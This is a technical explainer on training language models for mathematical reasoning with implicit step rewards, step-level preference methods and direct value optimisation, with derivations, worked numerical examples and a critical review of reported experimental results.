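
If log-ratios carry credit, a developer can train a scorer on outcomes alone and then read off scores for single steps. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, developed this idea. They use $r_\theta(y)$, the summed log-ratio in the DPO loss, as the score of a whole response, and the sum so far as the score of a partial one. They prove that the partial score is a soft average of the scores of all the ways to finish:

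$$\sum_{i=0}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta} \mid s_{t+1}\right]$$

The proof uses only the fact that the probabilities of all continuations add up to 1. The identity therefore holds for almost any two language models, including an untrained $\pi_\theta$, and does not show whether the scores are right. A partial score is reliable only if $r_\theta$ gives sensible scores to the solutions that could follow, most of which were not in the scorer's training data.

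Yuan and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a scorer on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems. The trained model then chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each MATH problem, written by three other models or model versions, and rated each solution by its worst step. Average accuracy was 50.4% for the scorer trained with DPO and 48.4% for one trained with cross-entropy, a loss that needs no pairs. A process reward model built by the *Math-Shepherd* method on the same data reached 47.8%, and collecting its labels and training it took 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Without this training, Llama reached 45.8% when its own probabilities served as scores.

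Choosing among solutions is again a weak test of whether a scorer can locate errors. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. They argue that training on whole responses leaves the credit for single steps "weakly identified", because many ways of dividing credit among the steps fit the same outcomes. Their method keeps the log-ratio but trains its running average at every token to predict the outcome, so it scores partial solutions directly.

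| Model and training | Choosing among solutions (% correct) | Finding errors (ProcessBench F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, DPO | 26.3 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, cross-entropy on whole responses | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained at every token | 28.1 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, cross-entropy on whole responses | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained at every token | 46.8 | 45.6 |

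Training at every token greatly improved the small model's error-finding and slightly improved its choice of solutions. The gap in error-finding was much smaller with the larger model, which suggests that a stronger model divides credit better on its own. ProcessBench solutions have a different format from the training data, so some of the gap may come from sensitivity to format.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRIME, which brought implicit rewards into online training. The policy and the scorer start as copies of the same model. In each round the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, a program checks them, and PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard. The scorer trains on the remaining outcomes and gives every token a log-ratio as its reward. PRIME adds these token rewards to the outcome reward, subtracts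 the average for the other solutions to the same problem, and updates the policy as PPO does.

After 240 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% when trained on outcome rewards alone. Each training step took about 28% longer. Updating the scorer during training mattered a great deal. A fixed scorer became less accurate as the policy changed, and a scorer with extra training on 500,000 responses from other models did worse than a plain copy of the starting policy.

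The gain does not show that the token rewards locate mistakes. PRIME credits each token with its own log-ratio plus all the later ones, which add up to the whole solution's score minus the score of the part already written. Cui and colleagues tried a version that only subtracted the partial score from the outcome reward, as PPO does with a critic's value, and it did much worse. By their formulas, the credit in the two versions differs only by the whole solution's score, which is the same for every token, so PRIME's lead cannot come from finer distinctions between tokens.

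Gao and colleagues found that the quality of the log-ratios affects the trained policy. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-0.6B averaged 14.5% after GRPO with outcome rewards, 14.0% when they added credit from a DPO-trained scorer, and 16.3% when they added credit from the scorer trained at every token. With Qwen3-8B, the averages were 33.5%, 34.3% and 36.3%. Credit from ordinary DPO log-ratios therefore helped little or not at all, while credit from log-ratios trained on partial solutions helped at both model sizes. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) has since applied a DPO-style version of the method to models that act over many turns, treating each action as a step.

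### Preferences between steps

A more direct solution is to compare single steps. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) observe that most wrong solutions start well, so that rejecting the whole solution also rejects correct steps. Their loss compares two possible next steps, $a_w$ and $a_l$, after the same partial solution $s$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid s)}\right)$$

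To build a pair, Lai and colleagues collect a solution with a wrong answer, and a person or GPT-4 finds its first wrong step. The model then writes new continuations from just before that step. The first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the preferred step if a check finds no error in it. In one pair, the rejected step gives −2505 + 12 × 210 as 30 instead of 15. The preferred step divides −2505 by 12 and finds the correct remainder, 3. They use the model's own steps because corrections by people or GPT-4 have a very low probability under the model, which makes them hard to learn.

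Training on about 10,000 preference pairs raised the MATH accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 61.7% to 64.7%, and of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 54.8% to 55.8%. These gains are modest, but they took fewer than 500 training steps.

Finding the first error takes a capable judge, but other methods compare steps by their estimated values, which require only checked answers. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, label preferences between steps automatically with Monte Carlo tree search. Xie and colleagues (2024) also use tree search. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), their method pairs steps that have high action values with steps that have low ones, and these values draw on the model's evaluation of its own steps.

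These methods estimate a number and then keep only which step had the higher one. The soft Bellman equation shows what that discards. Two steps from the same state share the same $V^*(s)$, so under the best policy the gap between their log-ratios is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_w \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l \mid s)} = V^*(s \circ a_w) - V^*(s \circ a_l)$$

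If the soft values after the two steps are 0.9 and 0.1, the gap should be 0.8. If they are 0.6 and 0.5, it should be 0.1. Preference training uses the same label, and therefore the same loss, in both cases, and it pushes both gaps past their targets.

Repeated, noisy comparisons can show how much better one step is than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better step would win 69% of comparisons in the first case and 52% in the second, so enough comparisons would distinguish the two cases. *GPO* (2025) proves that step-level DPO can have the same best policy as a method that weights each step by the exponential of its advantage divided by $\beta$. This can hold only if the labels reflect the size of the advantage, for instance because a better step wins more often when its lead is larger. Always labelling the step with the higher estimate as the winner removes that information.

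A label that records only which step is preferred also doesn't show how uncertain that preference is. Suppose two steps have true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and a developer samples eight continuations from each. The worse step will have more successes about a quarter of the time, and training then gives the reversed label full weight. If the true rates were 0.9 and 0.1, the label would almost never be reversed.

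Several methods restore some of the lost information. *CPL* (2024) adds the estimated advantages to the DPO loss because the differences vary widely between pairs. *TPO* (2024) trains on ranked lists of responses instead of pairs and adjusts the reward of each step. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) uses a process reward model's scores for all the steps, whereas Step-DPO uses only the first wrong step. Zhang and colleagues designed DVO in response to the same loss of information, and it trains without comparing responses.

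### When the preferred response becomes less likely

Because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' sums, it can fall even as the preferred response becomes less likely. In the numerical example, the correct solution had a sum of +0.40 and the wrong one −0.60, for a loss of 0.31. If the sums became −0.50 and −2.00, the loss would fall to 0.20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the correct solution would then be about 150 times less likely than under the reference model.

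Developers have often observed this fall in practice, and Rafailov and colleagues argue that it is partly to be expected. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the log-ratio equals minus a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The average log-ratio starts at zero and must become negative as soon as the policy changes. Developers commonly train the reference model on the preferred responses first, which makes those responses typical of what it generates, so their probability falls too. In the summarisation experiment, the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected responses fell after this initial training, while the gap between them grew. Without it, the log-ratios of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

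This explanation doesn't justify the fall when a model trains on its own correct and incorrect solutions. The preferred responses are then only some of what the reference model writes, and the incorrect ones alone can make the average negative. By the summed equation, the log-ratio of a correct solution under the best policy is $(1 - V^*(s_0))/\beta$, which is never negative. If the reference model succeeds 60% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy makes every correct solution about 1.67 times as likely and nearly eliminates the incorrect ones. So when training lowers the probability of a correct solution, it moves that probability away from its value under the policy that DPO is meant to find.

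The loss function does not control where the lost probability goes, and Rafailov and colleagues warn that it can go to responses outside the data. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports the related finding that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of preferred ones. It links this to DPO's sensitivity to the quality of the earlier fine-tuning.

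Two remedies from 2024 add a term to the loss that depends only on the preferred response. Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, by Pang and colleagues, adds the usual fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, which rises as that response becomes less likely.

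Scoring each response separately may not be enough to preserve a policy's ability to solve problems. When Yuan and colleagues tested their scorers on solving MATH problems, accuracy fell from 45.2% to 25.8% after DPO. It also fell to 28.6% after cross-entropy training, even though that loss directly raises the log-ratio of each correct solution. KTO, which also needs no pairs, raised accuracy to 46.6% but produced the worst of the four scorers they tried.

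## How does direct value optimisation work?

DVO applies the soft Bellman equation at each step of a response, whereas DPO uses only the equation's sum over the whole response. DVO trains the policy so that its log-ratio at each step is as close as possible to the estimated change in value.

### The loss

Write $\hat{V}$ for the estimated value. For a step $a_t$ taken from the partial solution $s_t$, the DVO loss is

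$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DVO}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \Big[\,r(s_t,a_t) + \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)\Big]\right)^2$$

averaged over the steps in the training data. The log-ratio is the policy's departure from the reference model at this step, and the bracket is the target, a fixed number. The target is the change in value, except at the last step, where the outcome replaces the next value.

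The constant $\beta$ converts changes in value into changes in probability. A policy meets a target of $\delta$ when it writes the step $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as often as the reference model. The table applies this to the wrong solution of $\sqrt{x+6} = x$, with $\beta = 0.1$, the setting Zhang and colleagues used when they introduced DVO. Policies A and B are the two imaginary policies that DPO could not distinguish, and their columns show log-ratios multiplied by $\beta$.

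| Step | Target | Required change in probability | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares both sides | +0.20 | × 7.4 | +0.10 | −0.60 |
| Divides by $x$ | −0.05 | × 0.61 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Makes the sign error | −0.65 | × 0.0015 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| Factorises and answers 2 | −0.10 | × 0.37 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Summed over the four steps, the DVO loss is 0.0075 for Policy A and 0.54 for Policy B, whereas the DPO loss was 0.31 for both. The DVO loss is lower for Policy A because that policy assigns the penalty to the step with the sign error.

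The size of each update depends on how far a step's log-ratio is from its target. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and the update changes each step's log-probability in proportion to its target. The update shrinks as the log-ratio approaches the target and reverses if it overshoots, whereas DPO has no such stopping point. The targets along a correct solution add up to $1 - \hat{V}(s_0)$, which is never negative, so a policy that meets them makes that solution at least as likely as it was under the reference model.

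DVO estimates the starting value, so it doesn't need the preference pairs that DPO uses to cancel it. Each step has its own numerical target, so DVO can train on all eight solutions to a question when one is correct and seven are wrong. The model still learns almost nothing from a question it never solves, because all the values and targets are then 0 and training only keeps the policy near the reference model.

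### Derivation from soft Q-learning

Q-learning is a classical method that trains a network to predict the value of an action. It compares each prediction with the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the next state. Soft Q-learning adapts this to policies that earn a bonus for randomness. It fits the present problem because the penalty for leaving the reference model splits into two parts:

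$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) - \beta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The first part depends only on which step the policy writes, so Zhang and colleagues count it as reward and define $R(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)$. The second part is the bonus for randomness. With that bonus, the best policy and its values satisfy three equations, where $s'$ is the state after step $a$:

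$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}$$

The third equation rearranges to $Q(s,a) = \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s)$. A language model already outputs $\log \pi$, so it can double as the network that predicts action values, provided that something else supplies $V(s)$. Soft Q-learning minimises the squared difference between the prediction and its target:

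$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\underbrace{\beta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + V_\theta(s_t)}_{\text{prediction}} - \underbrace{\big[r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) + \hat{V}(s_{t+1})\big]}_{\text{target}}\Big)^2$$

Combining the $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta \log \pi_\theta$ terms gives the log-ratio and leaves one unknown, $V_\theta(s_t)$. Ordinary soft Q-learning uses the second equation to compute it from the network's action values. A language model's probabilities do not determine it, because they fix the action values only up to a constant at each state. Zhang and colleagues replace $V_\theta(s_t)$ with the estimate $\hat{V}(s_t)$, which gives the DVO loss.

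This substitution makes training simpler, since neither value in the target depends on the network and the problem becomes an ordinary regression. It also removes a safeguard. The second equation is what makes the probabilities of all possible steps add up to 1. An outside estimate preserves this only if it satisfies the same relation:

$$\hat{V}(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(r(s,a) + \hat{V}(s'))/\beta}$$

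### The training procedure

Before DVO begins, the model has to learn to write solutions in separate steps. Zhang and colleagues gave each model a few worked examples and instructions to use at most eight steps, put a blank line between them and finish with "Final Answer:". Each model then wrote 64 solutions to each of 10,000 problems from MetaMath, a collection of 395,000 mathematics problems with answers. They fine-tuned each model on its own correct solutions, which taught it the format without introducing reasoning from any other source.

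In each round of DVO, the current policy explores 10,000 problems by Monte Carlo tree search, with one tree per problem and one reasoning step per node. Each search runs for at most 80 iterations and expands the steps to which the policy assigns the highest probability, up to a breadth of five and a depth of eight. A finished solution receives the outcome reward, and each node's value is the visit-weighted average that the search backs up.

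Zhang and colleagues select up to four positive and four negative solutions from each tree, with a limit of 80,000 solutions per round. The policy trains on these solutions for three passes, using the estimated values along each one as targets. The updated policy then builds new trees for the next round. On the mathematics problems, the models trained for three rounds. The training is offline because the data change only between rounds.

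The policy update uses only two networks, the policy and the frozen reference model. The search has already produced the values, so no critic needs to be trained alongside the policy. Wang and colleagues, who also start from the soft Bellman equation, do train a value network together with the policy, as does *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024). DVO can also take its values from a network trained beforehand on finished solutions, which stays fixed while the policy trains.

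The version Zhang and colleagues published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 describes the same squared-error loss and the same two sources of values. It calls the method "offline", which the February preprint's abstract did not, and adds coding tasks and a comparison with online GRPO.

### Average values in place of soft values

The derivation is about soft values, but the search and the outcome-trained network both estimate average outcomes. A small calculation made for this reference shows how much the difference matters. Suppose three next steps are possible from some state and $\beta$ is 0.1.

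| Next step | Reference probability | Value after the step | Target probability, average value | Target probability, soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 0.80 | 3.69 | 0.97 |
| Middling | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Poor | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Sum | 1 | | 3.81 | 1 |

The average value of the state is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.60. The good step therefore has a target of +0.20, and to meet it the policy would have to write the step 7.4 times as often as the reference model, with a probability of 3.69. No policy can do that. The soft value comes from the relation at the end of the derivation:

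$$0.1 \times \log\left(0.5\,e^{8} + 0.3\,e^{5} + 0.2\,e^{2.5}\right) \approx 0.734$$

With 0.734 as the present value, the three targets fall by the same amount and the probabilities add up to 1.

This problem is a general one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, proposed a method with the same loss as DVO, apart from a constant factor, two months before the DVO preprint. They note that with average values the target probabilities always add up to at least 1, so the target is generally "not a valid policy". This is because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). The sum is exactly 1 only when all the steps have the same value, in which case there is nothing to learn.

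The size of the excess depends on $\beta$. In the example, the sum is 1.02 when $\beta$ is 1, 3.8 when it is 0.1, and about 240 million when it is 0.01. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the soft value tends to the average reward as $\beta$ grows and to the highest reward as $\beta$ shrinks. Averages are therefore a good substitute for soft values only when the penalty is strong, and a strong penalty leaves the policy little room to improve.

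Zhang and colleagues justify using the plain outcome reward by remarking that when the search estimates soft values, the bonus for randomness cancels the penalty term. This is true of solutions that the reference model writes itself, because $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ is then zero for every step. But the averages then estimate the value of the reference model, while the soft value in the derivation belongs to the best policy. In the example, the best policy chooses the steps with probabilities 0.97, 0.03 and 0.002, and the two terms don't cancel. Its average value is 0.790 and its penalty is 0.057, which leaves a soft value of 0.734, compared with only 0.60 for the reference model.

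So far we have converted only the present value and left 0.80, 0.50 and 0.25 unchanged. If these numbers are success rates under the reference model, they need converting too. The earlier formula for rewards of 1 and 0 gives soft values of 0.978, 0.931 and 0.861 for them, and 0.949 for the present 0.60. The best policy's probabilities are then 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08, a much gentler change than the earlier 0.97, 0.03 and 0.002. Those earlier probabilities are right for a policy that can improve only this step and must let the reference model finish. A policy that also improves its later steps can recover from a poor step more often, so it has less reason to avoid one.

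When $\beta$ is small, the fully converted target is a policy that multiplies a step's probability by about $p'/p$, where $p$ and $p'$ are the success rates before and after the step. This best policy makes the good step 1.33 times as likely (0.80/0.60), while DVO's target makes it 7.4 times as likely. The sign error in the worked example becomes 0.13 times as likely (0.10/0.75), compared with 0.0015 times under DVO's target.

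DVO's targets therefore have the right sign, since a step's target is positive exactly when the step raises the chance of success. But they are the wrong size, and in the three-step example the log-ratios they require are four to seven times too large. For small changes, the correct log-ratio, $\log(p'/p)$, is close to $(p'-p)/p$, which DVO would use if $\beta$ equalled the current success rate $p$. A fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 is about right where the policy succeeds one time in ten, but it makes the targets too large where the policy usually succeeds.

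The tree search weights branches by visits, which changes these numbers again. If 80% of its visits went to the good step, 15% to the middling one and 5% to the poor one, the estimated present value would be 0.73, and the target probabilities in the example would add up to 1.06. If it visited all three equally, the estimate would be 0.52 and the sum 8.8. A search that concentrates on good steps can therefore produce an estimate close to 0.734, but only by chance.

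### Fitting targets that no policy can meet

When its targets can't all be met, a squared-error fit produces a compromise. If training weights the three steps by their reference probabilities, the policy with the lowest loss gives them probabilities of about 0.91, 0.09 and 0.006. Almost all of the error falls on the good step, whose log-ratio reaches only 0.59 against a target of 2.0. The other two log-ratios come within 0.25 of their targets.

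Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out this compromise in general. They studied a method behind the Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models, which fits log-ratios to the reward minus the average reward. It treats a whole response as one action and replaces the reference model with the latest policy as training proceeds, but the mathematics carries over to a single step. Let $\rho$ be the fitted policy's probability for an action divided by the old one, and $\Delta$ the action's value minus the average. Their solution, which they write with a special function called Lambert's W, is equivalent to

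$$\log \rho + \kappa \rho = \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

where $\kappa$ is a single constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The extra term $\kappa\rho$ grows with the ratio itself, so it restrains large increases most and hardly affects steps that become rare.

Xu and colleagues prove that this is the best policy for a different objective, which adds the chi-squared divergence, the average of $(\rho - 1)^2$ over the old policy's responses, as a second penalty alongside the KL divergence. Using averages instead of soft values therefore keeps the policy closer to the old one than the target in the last column of the table is, and the effect is strongest where success is rare. In the three-step example, the result is still further from the old policy than the fully converted 0.67, 0.25 and 0.08. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting $\beta$ to each problem's success rate, which agrees with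 the calculation above, but they leave this for later work.

The compromise also depends on the data. As Ritter and colleagues note for whole responses, when the value is exactly soft, the best policy has zero error on every possible response, so it minimises the loss whichever responses the developer samples. With average values, some error always remains, and the choice of examples affects how it is spread across responses. DVO trains on four positive and four negative solutions per tree, which are not a random sample of the policy's output. This hardly matters in the three-step example, where weighting all three steps equally changes the fit only to 0.90, 0.09 and 0.006. It could matter more when the data leave out most of the alternatives.

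Real data do leave out some possible steps. A reasoning step may be dozens of tokens long, and any particular wording may have a tiny probability. A policy could make one such wording 7.4 times as likely by taking probability from steps that are not in the data. The conflict appears only when the network generalises, so that every way of squaring both sides becomes more likely at once. If the reference model already squares both sides more than 14% of the time, the whole group cannot become 7.4 times as likely, because its total probability would exceed 1. How strongly this limits DVO in practice depends on the network.

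Exact soft values would remove the inconsistency, but they are hard to estimate from a few samples. With $\beta = 0.1$ and eight sampled solutions, a single success raises the estimated soft value from 0 to 0.79, but raises the average only from 0 to 0.125. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with 16 answers per problem, the version with estimated soft values was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger $\beta$. The version with averages stayed stable and scored 19.6% on two years of a mathematics competition, compared with 13.8% for GRPO.

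A larger $\beta$ smooths the estimate. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) computes the soft value of each question from eight solutions with $\beta = 0.5$, then fits the log-ratios with $\beta = 0.001$. With the larger $\beta$, one success in eight gives a soft value of 0.29 instead of 0.79. The two settings are inconsistent, so this method too has targets that no policy can meet, but its accuracy was still on a par with PPO and GRPO.

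Liu and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why such targets do so little harm. If the average-value advantages are exact and the training data give some weight to every possible step, the policy that minimises the loss is better than the reference model once the KL penalty is included, unless the reference model is already the best policy. DVO does not quite meet these conditions, because its values come from a skewed search and its data contain only a few selected solutions. The theorem also guarantees only an improvement, not the optimum that the soft Q-learning derivation describes, which is a reason to repeat the procedure over several rounds.

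## Did direct value optimisation beat preference training in experiments?

DVO beat every preference method tested in the mathematics experiments that introduced it, scoring 1.5 to 4 points above the best competing method. It was only slightly ahead on commonsense questions. Both results come from Zhang and colleagues, who developed DVO, and it is unclear whether the other methods were trained as much.

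### Mathematics problems

Zhang and colleagues trained three models from 2024: the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Math-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. They compared DVO with four other methods that train a model on its own solutions: rejection-sampling fine-tuning, DPO, Step-DPO and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation). Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model to imitate only its correct solutions. KTO labels each solution as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of solutions.

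The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. The first row gives each model's score after it had learned to write in separate steps, but before any of the five methods.

| Training | DeepSeek-Math 7B, GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math 7B, MATH | Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | Llama-3 8B, MATH | Llama-3 70B, GSM8K | Llama-3 70B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.4 | 44.4 | 74.6 | 22.5 | 85.4 | 34.9 |
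| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 81.0 | 44.1 | 75.6 | 23.4 | 86.3 | 34.8 |
| DPO | 82.1 | 46.0 | 75.3 | 22.3 | 82.7 | 32.6 |
| KTO | 83.0 | 44.0 | 76.0 | 24.1 | 86.5 | 35.8 |
| Step-DPO | 82.0 | 45.7 | 76.6 | 23.3 | 87.7 | 36.7 |
| DVO | 85.2 | 47.6 | 80.6 | 26.5 | 90.7 | 40.3 |

DVO has the highest score in every column. Its lead over the next-best method is 2.2 to 4.0 points on GSM8K and 1.6 to 3.6 points on MATH. (The text of the preprint gives the MATH leads for the two Llama models as 2.7 and 4.1 points, but the scores in its own table give 2.4 and 3.6.)

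On a third test, AGIEval-Math, DVO led by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a test of generalisation, but it may be too similar to MATH for that, since each starting model's scores on the two tests were about a point apart.

In the final version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that DVO beats offline preference methods by 4% to 6%. This margin is larger than DVO's leads over the best rival in the preprint. The three added coding tasks may have raised the margin, or it may be measured against a typical baseline instead of the strongest one.

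Luck in the choice of test questions doesn't easily explain the leads. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so the standard error of the difference between two models is about one point, even if we treat their scores as independent. On GSM8K, which has about 1,300 problems, it is 1.2 to 1.6 points. Each lead with DeepSeek-Math is small enough to be chance on its own, but most of the leads with the Llama models are too large. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because Zhang and colleagues averaged three tests of each trained model but report no error bars or repeated training runs.

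The other methods gained little, which seems to be normal for them. In *MDPO* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scored 54.2% on MATH before training, 54.6% after DPO and 55.1% after Step-DPO. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model's drop of more than two points after DPO is harder to interpret. DPO can damage a model's ability to solve problems, as Yuan and colleagues found with their scorers, but unsuitable settings or one bad run could also have caused the drop. DVO leads DPO by about eight points on this model, but more than two of those points come from DPO's decline.

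### Did every method have the same training?

The most serious doubt is whether the baselines had as many training rounds as DVO, which was scored after three rounds, each with new search trees. In describing the baselines, Zhang and colleagues write that all the methods used the same trees in the first round, which implies that the baselines also had later rounds. But according to an appendix, all the training data for the comparison came from the first round. The preprint does report that the methods had the same number of training steps. Even so, if the baselines trained only on first-round data, part of DVO's lead comes from two further rounds of fresh solutions, which would probably have helped the other methods too. If the baselines did have three rounds, their data still differed from DVO's after the first, because each policy generated its own search trees.

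The commonsense experiments don't have this problem because Zhang and colleagues used a single round. They trained Llama-3-8B on about 7,000 questions from three datasets, then tested it on those three and on SciQ, a science question dataset not used in training.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | KTO | Step-DPO | DVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 81.2 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 82.2 | 84.2 |
| CSQA | 74.1 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 79.3 |
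| ARC-Challenge | 79.7 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| SciQ | 90.7 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 91.6 | 92.4 |

DVO improved the model by about three points on average, compared with 2.4 for KTO. On ARC-Challenge, DVO was slightly behind Step-DPO. DVO's lead of 0.8 points on OpenBookQA amounts to four of the test's 500 questions.

The lead in mathematics may have come from the extra rounds, from differences between the tasks, or from both. A model can often choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question after poor reasoning, so the outcome is a noisier guide to the quality of each step. Multiple-choice questions also need fewer steps, so there is less credit to divide among them. Comparing every method's mathematics scores after one round would show whether the lead depended on the extra rounds.

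The methods also trained on different amounts of text. For each question, Step-DPO had at most eight steps, in four pairs, while DVO had up to 64, from eight solutions of up to eight steps each. Zhang and colleagues' version of Step-DPO was also weaker than Lai and colleagues' original, because it paired steps by their estimated values instead of having a judge find the first error.

KTO is the fairest comparison because, like DVO, it trained on up to four good and four bad solutions per question. DVO beat it by 2.2 to 4.6 points on GSM8K and by 2.4 to 4.5 on MATH. The training data were still not quite the same, since Zhang and colleagues selected KTO's solutions by whether the answer was correct and DVO's by the estimated values of their steps.

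All the methods were trained with the same settings, including a $\beta$ of 0.1, which was the best value for DVO in a separate experiment. This choice probably didn't hurt DPO, at least. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) gives DPO's average score on six mathematics tests for four values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 1, in two sets of runs. The averages varied by 1.4 points in one set and 2.5 in the other, but the score at 0.1 was within 0.3 points of the best in both. The shared learning rate is a bigger concern, because a rate that suits a squared-error loss may not suit the other losses.

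### Where does the gain come from?

Zhang and colleagues ran several more experiments, each changing one part of DVO. They published most of the results as graphs, so how the methods rank is clearer than how much they differ.

The most useful experiment tests the squared-error loss without step-level values. Response-level DVO treats a whole solution as one action, with a single target equal to its outcome minus the estimated starting value. With Llama-3-8B, it did better than DPO and worse than ordinary DVO, so both the squared-error loss and the step-level targets seem to contribute.

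Neither conclusion is secure, however. Moving from DPO to response-level DVO changes the loss, but it also removes the need for pairs. KTO also works without pairs, but doesn't use DVO's loss, and on this model it beat DPO by 0.7 points on GSM8K and 1.8 on MATH. Some of response-level DVO's gain could therefore come from dropping pairs. Dropping pairs doesn't always help. *PRO-Step* (2026) compares DPO and KTO on the same step-level data, for models that answer questions by retrieving documents. DPO's answers exactly matched the expected ones 34.5% of the time, and KTO's 28.0%. KTO also did worse than training the model to imitate the good steps. This result is a reason for caution about unpaired training in general, but it doesn't test numerical values, because the KTO run labelled each step 0 or 1.

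The gain from response-level to step-level DVO also has two possible explanations. The step values may identify which steps the policy should change. Or having a separate target for each step may help by itself, because it prevents the policy from meeting the total with large changes in a few places. A control run could test this by giving each step an equal share of the solution's total target. If that did as well as ordinary DVO, the estimated step values would not be contributing to the gain.

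Zhang and colleagues trained a value network on outcomes, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used it instead of the tree search to label the DVO training data. The search values gave better results. Since only the labels changed, this is fairly strong evidence that DVO's performance depends on the quality of its targets. It doesn't show that the search values are closer to the policy's true chances of success, because nobody compared either set with results from a large number of continuations.

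Accuracy also dropped noticeably when the search ran for few iterations, and more than 40 iterations per problem generally gave better results. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to more accurate values, but a longer search also finds more finished solutions, so the training examples change along with their labels. GSM8K scores were more sensitive to the number of iterations than MATH scores. They hypothesise that this is because easy problems call for finer distinctions between steps.

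DVO worked best with $\beta = 0.1$ and did worse with larger or smaller values. A small $\beta$ requires very large changes in probability, while a large one allows the policy to change very little. Other methods that fit log-ratios by squared error are also sensitive to $\beta$. *Off-Policy Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used $\beta = 0.02$ for a model whose responses were about 600 tokens long. With 0.2 the policy stayed too close to the reference model, and with 0.002 it moved so far that training became unstable. Another model, which wrote about 5,000 tokens, needed 0.002 because the log-ratio in that method is summed over the whole response. DVO sums the log-ratio over one step, so its best $\beta$ probably depends on step length, and 0.1 may not suit models that write longer steps.

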